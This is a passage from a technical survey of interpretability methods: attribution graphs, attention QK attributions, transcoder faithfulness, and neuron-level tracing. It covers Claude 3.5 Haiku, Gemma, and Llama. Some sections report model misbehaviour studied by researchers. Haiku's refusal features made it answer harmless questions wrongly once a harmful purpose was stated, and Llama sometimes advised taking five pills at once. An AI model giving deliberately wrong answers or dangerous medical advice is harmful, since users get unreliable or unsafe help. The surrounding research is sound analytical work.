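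The features for specific harms are mostly active on ordinary text, such as a passage about a software backdoor, while the general features are mostly active in chats where the user asks for something harmful. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm during pretraining, when it is first trained on large amounts of text, and that fine-tuning then connects this knowledge to general "harmful request" features, which trigger a refusal.

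They also found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because a dictionary trained on text with few refusals is unlikely to learn features for them, even if the model has them. A more direct test would trace the same requests before and after fine-tuning. *Do I Know This Entity?* reports a partly similar result for unknown names. Its features came from the base model, but strengthening the "unknown" feature also produced refusals in the chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning reused something already in the base model.

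### Steps that switch something off

Attribution graphs include only active features, which limits what they can show about the Jordan question. If Jordan's name switches the "can't answer" features off completely, a graph traced back from "Basketball" can show what promoted that word but not what suppressed the apology. The same problem arises for Karpathy, where the main question is why Haiku did not decline.

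Lindsey and colleagues found the missing step by comparing prompts. They looked for features that were active on at least one of the Jordan and Batkin questions, then traced the inputs to the "can't answer" features on the Jordan question, where these were weak or inactive. This works if the researcher can think of a suitable second prompt. Without one, the researcher has tens of millions of inactive features to consider, most of them irrelevant.

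One possible solution is to remove active features one at a time and see which inactive ones become active. Using connections that hold across prompts does not readily solve the problem, because adjusting them for which features are active together can miss a feature that reliably switches another off.

### Refusals with no visible origin

Error nodes cause a different blind spot. With the malware request in scrambled spelling, features related to refusal were active where Haiku's answer began, but error nodes hid what had activated them. The transcoder was trained mostly on more ordinary text, so it probably failed to reproduce much of what the MLP layers did with this request.

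Tracing the same request in normal spelling is less helpful here because, even if it revealed a clear route to refusal, Haiku may not use that route on the scrambled version. The problem also occurs in other models and with ordinary spelling. In their multi-laboratory review, Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

A tester who can only prompt the model can still investigate such a refusal by restoring or replacing one word at a time and recording how often the model refuses. This could identify which words matter even when the graph cannot, but not the steps the model uses to recognise them.

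## Multiple-choice answers, where attention decides

Circuit tracing can miss the decisive step even when error nodes don't hide it, because the method leaves out part of the computation by design. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku chose B. In its graph, a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" promotes the answer "B", and so does the token "B" itself. Haiku evidently copied the letter from the right option, but the graph doesn't show how it picked out that option.

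The gap arises because the method holds attention patterns fixed, so its graphs don't show why a head attended where it did. This mattered little in the Dallas case, but answering a multiple-choice question depends mostly on choosing where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which the omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

A tester with only prompts can learn what the model's choice depends on, which the graph leaves out. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) cites black-box studies that vary multiple-choice prompts and watch how the predictions change. For example, a tester could move 1945 from option B to option C. If the model still answers B, it probably favours the letter, but if it switches to C, it is following the content. This test doesn't reveal how the model recognises the right content.

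### Induction heads and Aunt Sally

The same gap appears on a much simpler prompt: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows strong connections from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why Haiku attended to that word and not to "visiting" or "sad".

Researchers already had a good explanation for this kind of copying in small models. An attention head computes a query vector at the position it attends from and a key vector at each position it could attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. Researchers call this part of the head the QK circuit. The OV circuit determines what the head copies from those positions, and only this part appears in an attribution graph.

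Copying a repeated pattern takes two heads in different layers. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) explains them with the sequence "a b c a b", which should continue with "c". A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and records which token was there, so the position of "c" also carries the information "preceded by b". At the second "b", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "c". In the same way, the position of "Sally" carries a record of "Aunt", so an induction head can attend to it from the second "Aunt". Chris Olah describes this in terms of features in the July edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), where the previous-token head turns a feature *X* into prev(*X*), and the induction head matches *X* with prev(*X*) and makes the model output whatever came next.

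Because this circuit does not depend on what the tokens mean, researchers can find induction heads by repeating a string of random tokens and measuring where each head attends. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also required that a head promote the token it attends to. Only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed both tests, and none of the 7 was among the ten that the paper calls opinion heads, which respond when the prompt suggests an answer. Without access to the heads, a tester could still give a model a repeated random string and see whether it continues the pattern.

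### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Four months after the original method, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover attention patterns. The extension relies on the form of the attention score. Let *x*_q be the residual stream at the position that attends and *x*_k the stream at a position it might attend to. Leaving aside normalisation, a head's score for this pair of positions is

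score = *x*_qᵀ *W*_QK *x*_k

where the matrix *W*_QK combines the head's query and key weights. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each stream when the other is held constant. If sparse autoencoders describe both streams as sums of features, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j *a*_i *b*_j (*v*_iᵀ *W*_QK *v*_j) + terms for biases and errors

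Here *a*_i and *b*_j are the activations of a query-side and a key-side feature, and *v*_i and *v*_j are their vectors. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions.

In an invented example, a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer has an activation of 3 at the end of the prompt, and a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 2 on 1945, which is option B. If the factor in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to B's score. If everything else adds 1 to each option's score, the scores for A, B and C are 1, 4 and 1. To get its attention pattern, the head exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. Counting only these three positions, B gets 91 per cent of the attention, up from the third that each option would get without the pair.

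The final division also makes the attention on each position depend on the scores of the others. If some other pair of features raised the score of A to 4, the attention on B would fall to 49 per cent even though B had not changed. QK attributions explain the scores but do not directly explain this dependence. A researcher can inspect the scores at every position, including the terms that lower them, but has to find the important ones by hand. Many models also adjust queries and keys according to position, which affects the score, but no feature in the residual stream represents this adjustment.

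The number of feature pairs is another difficulty. With 100 active features on each side, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions, and with 200 it has 40,000. Kamath and colleagues sort the feature pairs by size and read the largest, which they call "somewhat brute force".

Two other papers try to make the problem smaller. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divide the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable components. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead describes further training that makes most of the model's attention weights zero. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90 per cent of the attribution between features. The resulting explanation applies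 to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

### Giving each head its share of an edge

Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. In a transcoder graph, an edge between distant layers adds up every route through the attention layers in between, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of those layers. In a model with 16 heads per layer, information can pass through any one head or bypass them all, which gives 17 possibilities per layer and about 1.4 million routes over five layers.

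Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer of the residual stream and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each route then passes through at most one head. The part of an edge from feature *s* to feature *t* that head *h* carries, its head loading, is

loading_h = *a*_s *a*_t (*v*_tᵀ *O*_h *V*_h *v*_s) × attention_h(*p*_s, *p*_t)

where *O*_h and *V*_h are the matrices of the head's OV circuit, and the last factor is the attention from the target's position to the source's. A researcher picks an edge, finds the heads with the largest loadings, and then reads those heads' QK attributions.

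Because the graph uses autoencoder features instead of transcoder features, edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. The group also tried replacing the attention layers with a sparse imitation and adding autoencoders on their outputs. In both cases, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

Researchers are still working on ways to replace the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces a layer's heads with thousands of sparse ones that each write in a single direction. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), researchers can now combine these heads with transcoders in graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B, and list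 the pairs of features that contribute most to each head's attention.

### What the pairs of features revealed

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that Haiku's attention heads use the meaning of the words as well as their order. The heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt attend to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads moves "Aunt" information onto "Sally" by matching features for first names with features for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.".

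To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the heads with high loadings, without changing what those heads copied. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and named typical aunts instead. This took changes to between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. When the researchers held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so other heads probably compensate when some stop attending.

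The researchers' explanation of the multiple-choice answer has a precedent in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which studied DeepMind's Chinchilla. In that model, "content gatherer" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the content of the right answer, and "correct letter" heads use the gathered information to select the matching letter. In Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found a fairly small group of heads that match the need for a multiple-choice answer with a "correct answer" feature on the right option. These heads tend to attend to correct answers anyway, but do so more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice. Weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to A or C changed Haiku's answer in line with this explanation.

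This explains how Haiku finds the option it has marked as correct, but only partly explains how it marks that option. Features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the question's subject both seem to contribute to the marking. Error nodes hide how the information gets from the question to the option.

The same approach explained the missing step in the French version of the opposites task. A limited set of attention heads carries the change from "small" to "large", and query-side features for opposites help direct them. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible".

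Haiku also uses attention to answer yes-or-no questions, for example to agree that a banana is yellow and deny that it is red. "Concordance" heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance" heads do so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the more expected method, in which Haiku would recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question.

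The same heads seem to check whether sums are correct. When asked whether 18+5=23, Haiku detects that 18 and 23 are five apart, apparently without first calculating the total. A tester who sees the right answer could easily assume that the model added the numbers.

### When the user announces a harmful purpose

Purvi Goel and three colleagues used these methods to explain a failure that a tester can produce with prompts alone. Their study, in the November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, uses 129 questions with two options each. Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent.

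Guessing would score about 50 per cent, and always choosing the wrong option would score zero. A tester who used only the harmful wording might therefore mistake Haiku's result for ignorance. Asking the same questions without the statement would correct that mistake, but it would not show what goes wrong inside the model.

The harmful context usually did not seem to change which option Haiku treats as true. The researchers used the "correct answer" feature as a proxy for this, and although its activation fell, it was still higher on the right option than on the wrong one in 93 per cent of cases. The heads that normally select the answer often attended more to the wrong option, so the interference must start before or within those heads. If Haiku had selected the right option as usual and then switched in a late layer, the heads would still have attended mainly to the right option.

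The remaining explanation was that refusal features disturb the heads' attention. One feature stood out, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect". In ordinary text, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. On the query side, it combines with "harm detection" features on the key side to lower the attention score. In one of these heads, the effect of this pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The refusal feature barely interacted with "correct answer" features, although one might have expected it to suppress them directly.

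| Model and condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Haiku, no harmful purpose stated | 100% |
| Haiku, harmful purpose stated | 48.1% |
| The same, with "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| The same, with "harm detection" strengthened on the wrong option | 81% |
| Base model, harmful purpose stated | 100% |

Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked as well as suppressing it generally. This is the best evidence that the feature acts through attention, because the narrower change leaves the feature's other effects in place.

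It is less clear why the right option loses more attention than the wrong one. If "harm detection" on the right option were the whole cause, weakening it should restore the answers, but this did not work consistently. Strengthening it on the wrong option did help, but required changes at more layers. Haiku may assess harm through many features, and the error terms interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways the researchers have not worked out.

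The base model was unaffected, but the results don't show whether fine-tuning created the mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions. Anthropic asks readers to treat findings in this series like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The researchers did find similar interactions when users list medical symptoms and Haiku tells them to see a doctor.

### What the same heads do on other text

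Both studies describe attention heads by their role on a particular kind of prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining what a head does across a wide range of ordinary text. They conclude that a head's behavior across such text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

Induction was the easiest case. One of Haiku's heads attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". It works like an ordinary induction head but matches the vowel sound instead of the word. Other heads match words across languages or pair the first items of two lists.

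Earlier work had studied one early-layer head because it helps measure the width of a line of text. The head also has two unrelated functions, connecting the pieces of long words and connecting the pieces of years, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", for example. When the researchers tested the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The QK attributions had not revealed this limit, and the individual examples had suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999.

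Luger and colleagues also returned to a head that selects multiple-choice answers. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head also helps Haiku classify the sentiment of a text and follow a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it seems to match something the model has marked as relevant with a need to repeat it. Different features are active in each case, but the head's key weights bring the "relevant" features close together. The researchers therefore suspect a single general behaviour, though they lack a description precise enough to test on new text.

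A pattern that holds up well in a controlled test can cover only part of a head's behaviour. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one city that didn't belong. In 98 per cent of them, a head in the middle layers attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. The pattern was much harder to see on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, for example, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had written features related to Zambia onto that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

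## Whether a trace describes the model or its substitute

Even with full access to a model's weights, a researcher using the method described so far traces a substitute for the model. Most nodes in the graph are features of a transcoder, which only imitates the model's MLP layers. The error terms make the substitute's outputs match the original model's on the prompt, but this match is not evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the steps the original model uses.

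A transcoder could produce the right numbers by different steps from the model's, just as two methods of addition can both give 95. It has to match the output of every layer, not just the final answer, which limits how much its steps can differ. Ameisen and colleagues hope that this constraint and varied training text will reduce the problem, but they say they cannot guarantee that a transcoder learns the model's own mechanisms.

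### How two steps can become one

A network small enough to write out in full shows what can go wrong. Its inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are each +1 or −1, and it computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

If *a* is +1 and *b* is −1, then *e* is 1. If they are the other way round, *f* is 1, and if they are equal, both neurons are 0. So *e* + *f* is 1 exactly when *a* XOR *b* is true, and *g* + *h* does the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer has one neuron:

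*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

This is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. The researchers who built the network chose its weights by hand, so they knew it works in two steps.

They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features wrote the second layer's output directly. Four of them each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true. A feature of this kind could be

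ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3)

which is 1 only if *a* and *c* are +1 and *b* and *d* are −1. With one such feature for each of the four combinations, their sum equals *i* on all 16 inputs. A graph of these features would show one route from the inputs to the intermediate values and a separate route from the inputs to the answer. In the real network, the answer is computed from the intermediate values, but the graph would have no connection between them.

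The researchers also trained a per-layer transcoder, which matched the network's outputs equally well and kept the second step. Its first-layer features could not write to the second layer, so it needed a second-layer feature to produce the answer.

The shortcut can stop matching the network when the inputs or the network change. If *a* is 2, *b* is −1, and *c* and *d* are both 1, the network outputs 1 but the four shortcut features add up to 0. Blocking the intermediate values from reaching the second layer makes the network always output 0 but doesn't affect the shortcut.

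### Why the sparsity penalty favours shortcuts

The sparsity loss charges for each active feature according to the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Suppose that a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length √4 = 2. If the transcoder used four features instead, each writing to one layer, it would pay for four vectors of length 1. With the activations and the constant *c* set to 1, the costs, before multiplying by λ, are

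one feature writing to four layers: tanh(2) ≈ 0.96

four features writing to one layer each: 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05

Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the loss. This is useful when the later layers only repeat the same information, which is the case the design was meant for. But the loss is the same when a later layer computes something new. In the toy network, a transcoder that copied the neurons would need three active features whenever the expression is true, while the shortcut needs one.

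One proposed remedy is to measure the length of each decoder vector separately and add the lengths, so that four vectors count as much as four features. An early attempt on Qwen3 models made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

Shortcuts should be harder to learn in a language model than in the toy network, because a shortcut has to list combinations of inputs and the toy network has only four. The evidence from real models is indirect. When the same researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, the first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. In cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the most likely output came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it built up steadily with depth.

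The two kinds of graph can also lead to different conclusions about the same output. Given the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence, Gemma 2 2B continues with "sell". In the per-layer graph, some features promote forms of "sell", and others promote present-tense verbs in general. The general features were also active on 11 of 20 new texts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". Gemma therefore seems to combine general grammar with its memory of the licence. The researchers found no counterpart to the general features in the cross-layer transcoder, and in its graph the output looked like pure memorisation.

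The steering result favours the per-layer account, but nobody knows the true circuit, and the per-layer graph may contain steps that Gemma doesn't use. A tester who could only prompt Gemma could write a made-up licence and see whether Gemma continues it with the right form of a verb. A correct continuation would show that Gemma has the grammar, but not that it uses the grammar on the real licence.

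### Copenhagen and Denmark

Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar case in their original paper. They traced the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which should continue with "Denmark". The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduces them all to features in the first layer.

Models may need such chains because the residual stream often grows from layer to layer, and the normalisation steps divide by its size. Information that a model writes only once therefore shrinks relative to what later layers add, unless they write it again.

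Merging the repetitions makes a graph easier to read. In two example graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. Shorter paths are also less likely to break. If a per-layer transcoder lacks a feature for one link, the researcher can't trace the path further back. On the prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the per-layer graph had almost the same completeness score as the cross-layer graph (0.78 against 0.80) but a much lower replacement score (0.37 against 0.61).

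The Copenhagen graph shows what merging can lose. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this makes it unfaithful if the interactions also occur in the original model. The omission hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the model linked Copenhagen with Denmark, but it could mislead someone who wants to know at which layer the link forms.

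The same problem affects the direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Haiku's graph. A cross-layer transcoder could produce them itself by absorbing part of the step through Texas. Replacing "Texas" with "California" gives good evidence that Haiku uses that step, but it does not show whether the direct connections belong to Haiku or to the transcoder.

### Changing both models in the same way

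Ameisen and colleagues also measured faithfulness more generally, by making the same change in the original model and its local replacement model and comparing the effects. They changed the residual stream at one token and held attention patterns fixed in both models. Some changes were in random directions, some followed a feature's encoder vector, and others came from altering an earlier feature. They consider the last kind most like what happens in normal use.

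At each later layer, they subtracted the activations of the unchanged run. If *v* is the resulting difference in the original model and *u* the difference in the replacement, the two measures are

cosine similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

normalised error = ‖*u* − *v*‖² / ‖*v*‖²

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity averaged about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. A perfect imitation would score 1 and 0. If *u* and *v* are equally long, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so these averages are consistent with the replacement's response being about the right size but pointing somewhat in the wrong direction.

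The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The direction drifted gradually, but the size became badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect normalisation is the cause. After a change, the original model recalculates the number by which it divides the residual stream, while the replacement keeps the old one.

Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs better, but they were slightly less faithful in direction and much less faithful in size. Lower reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee a more faithful graph. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine scores. Their error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest ones it then grew slightly faster. So although per-layer transcoders kept the second step in the toy network, this test does not support the claim that they are more faithful in general.

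### Treating graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues answer the objection by treating a graph as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening in the original model. On this view, a transcoder can be unfaithful in places and still help researchers find steps worth testing. In the experiment where Haiku answered "Sacramento" to a question about Dallas, Haiku's own later layers produced that answer, even if the transcoder used to plan the experiment was flawed.

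This is a good defence of the steps that a graph contains, but a much weaker way to find steps that it leaves out. Suppose a researcher tests the shortcut in the toy network on an input that makes the expression true. The researcher suppresses the feature that recognises this input and patches only the first layer. The intermediate values fall to 0, so the second layer also outputs 0 and the answer disappears, as the graph predicted. The test appears to confirm a direct route to the answer, although the effect passed through the step that the graph omits. To discover the mistake, the researcher would have to block the connection between the two layers, but nothing in the graph suggests doing so.

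Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse. They usually change a whole group of features and check whether the effects go in the expected direction, although the graph predicts a numerical effect for each pair of features. Tracing the same prompt with both kinds of transcoder would be a useful extra check, because a step that appears in only one graph is a good candidate for an intervention.

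### Different circuits for the same model

In the toy network, both transcoders reproduced every output perfectly but gave different circuits. Researchers therefore cannot identify one circuit as correct from reconstruction alone, even when they test every possible input.

A graph also depends on the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and these became more specific as the transcoder grew. A general feature can also have gaps, such as one for US cities that is not active on New York or Los Angeles because more specific features represent those cities. Two researchers with transcoders of different sizes could therefore draw different graphs of the same output, and they would have to group the features by hand before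 comparing the graphs.

The usual tests of a circuit have a similar weakness. To check whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers remove the rest of the model, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues, who found that the resulting scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the method of removal.

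The variation matters less for broad claims than for detailed ones. Researchers have found a group for "Texas" in Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, in Gemma with a per-layer one and in Llama with neurons. Three such different methods are unlikely to all produce the same false middle step. There is no comparable agreement about how many steps come before or after it, or about which direct connections are real.

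### Tracing the model's own neurons

A more radical response is to drop the transcoder and use the model's own neurons as nodes. This removes the reconstruction error, along with the imitation that could skip a step. Researchers had largely abandoned neurons because they seemed too hard to interpret, and circuits made of neurons seemed to need too many of them. Arora and colleagues argue that these circuits seemed so large partly because of earlier choices of method.

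Previous comparisons often used an MLP layer's output to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before the layer's second matrix mixes them. The resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller.

They also changed how they score each neuron. Their method, RelP, treats the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants, then multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient of the output. Llama's neurons multiply two numbers together, so this calculation would count the product twice. If the numbers are 3 and 4, multiplying each by its gradient gives 12, for a total of 24, but their product is only 12. RelP therefore halves each contribution to 6. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the averaged gradients they used before.

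They tested this on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. One prompt, "The athlete that the managers like", should continue with "does" rather than "do". For each of four sentence patterns, they selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. If *m* is the score of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, their measure of faithfulness is

(*m* with only the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* with the whole model − *m* with nothing)

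Here "nothing" means that every unit stays at its average activation. A circuit that fully accounts for the preference scores 1. About 200 neurons scored close to 1, and removing them almost eliminated the preference. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features needed about as many units.

This kind of faithfulness is narrower than mechanistic faithfulness. It shows that the neurons are enough to choose the verb, but not that a description of what they do is right. There are also far too many connections to read. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80 per cent on the same measure.

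For the Dallas question, the researchers traced the chat version of the model and found 257 neurons above their threshold. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched those in Haiku. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top prediction. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, led it to name capitals of other states. Across 50 questions about capitals, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital. These interventions are good evidence that the neurons affect the model's answers. The resemblance to Haiku's graph is weaker evidence, because the researchers knew what that graph looked like when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons.

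Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison may have underrated neurons, because it selected them by how active they were instead of applying the gradient-based tracing it used for transcoder features.

### Grouping and labelling neurons automatically

A list of 257 neurons is still too long to interpret comfortably by hand. *ADAG* automates this work. For each neuron, it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects. A language model then proposes descriptions of each group, and a second model predicts the group's behaviour from each description. *ADAG* scores each description by how closely these predictions match the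 real values.

On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 for what activates a group, about the same as a human expert's 0.78. For a group's effect on the output, they scored 0.81, compared with the expert's 0.65. The procedure had an advantage because it generated 20 candidates and kept the one with the best score.

A more practical test used a prompt that sometimes gets harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The user complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice, is in a hurry, and doesn't know which of five leftover pills to take. The model sometimes recommends taking all five. Other researchers had already found, by prompting alone, that the rate of harmful answers ranged from 0 to 88.5 per cent across more than 150 versions of the prompt.

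*ADAG* traced the same versions and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Two had especially clear effects. One is active on the word "pills" and seems to lead to a cautious answer, and the other is active on "ridiculous". The table shows the effect of switching each group off or doubling its activation, with 50 answers per condition.

| Change | Harmful answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 5% |
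| "Pills" group off | 88% | 21% |
| "Pills" group doubled | 20% | 7% |
| "Ridiculous" group off | 12% | 7% |
| "Ridiculous" group doubled | 90% | 13% |

A tester could learn that "ridiculous" makes harmful answers more likely just by replacing the word in prompts and comparing the rates. The trace also shows which neurons respond to the word, and that changing them is enough to alter the answer without changing the prompt. Both large increases also made more answers incoherent, so the changes affected more than the model's caution.

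### How many jobs a neuron has

Tracing through neurons is only informative if people can tell what the neurons do. In an informal essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that people usually can, and that the field drew the wrong conclusion from its early examples. In one of these, a circuit in an image model, a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, and researchers took this as evidence of superposition. Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit, now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published example of the right kind.

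On this account, a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs mostly developed from one another during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The essay treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata says the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

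The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using the description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage. The comparison was with random text, which is easier than telling apart two passages on similar subjects. The descriptions could also partly replace the neurons. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage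 from switching it off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions, and their descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the 92.2 per cent figure, pointing out that Goodfire's test left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. When this expert is included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of about 8. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12 per cent are enough for the same loss.

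inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose about twentyfold.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
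| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement, because that circuit only has to preserve the choice between two verbs, while these neurons have to preserve nearly everything the model predicts. Still, they show that a full account of even one token would be enormous. Haiku's largest transcoder needs only a few hundred active features per token, but it leaves part of the computation to error terms.

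Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, offer a different argument for neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on a seemingly unrelated prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't include the name.

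Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different things in different texts, so this does not show that each neuron has only one role. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact.

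The dispute is partly about what to measure. A neuron may respond to many kinds of text and still have a consistent effect. Its strong activations may be easy to describe even if its weak ones are not. The Goodfire figures also come from researchers' or models' judgements of what counts as one job. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90 per cent estimate.

### The cost that neurons remove

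Tracing through neurons removes the need to train a substitute. This is especially useful when a developer keeps updating a model, because every version includes its own neurons, while a transcoder trained on one version may not fit the next. Labels for neurons are also becoming easier to find. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability data and tools, announced in *The Residual Stream* (2026) that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

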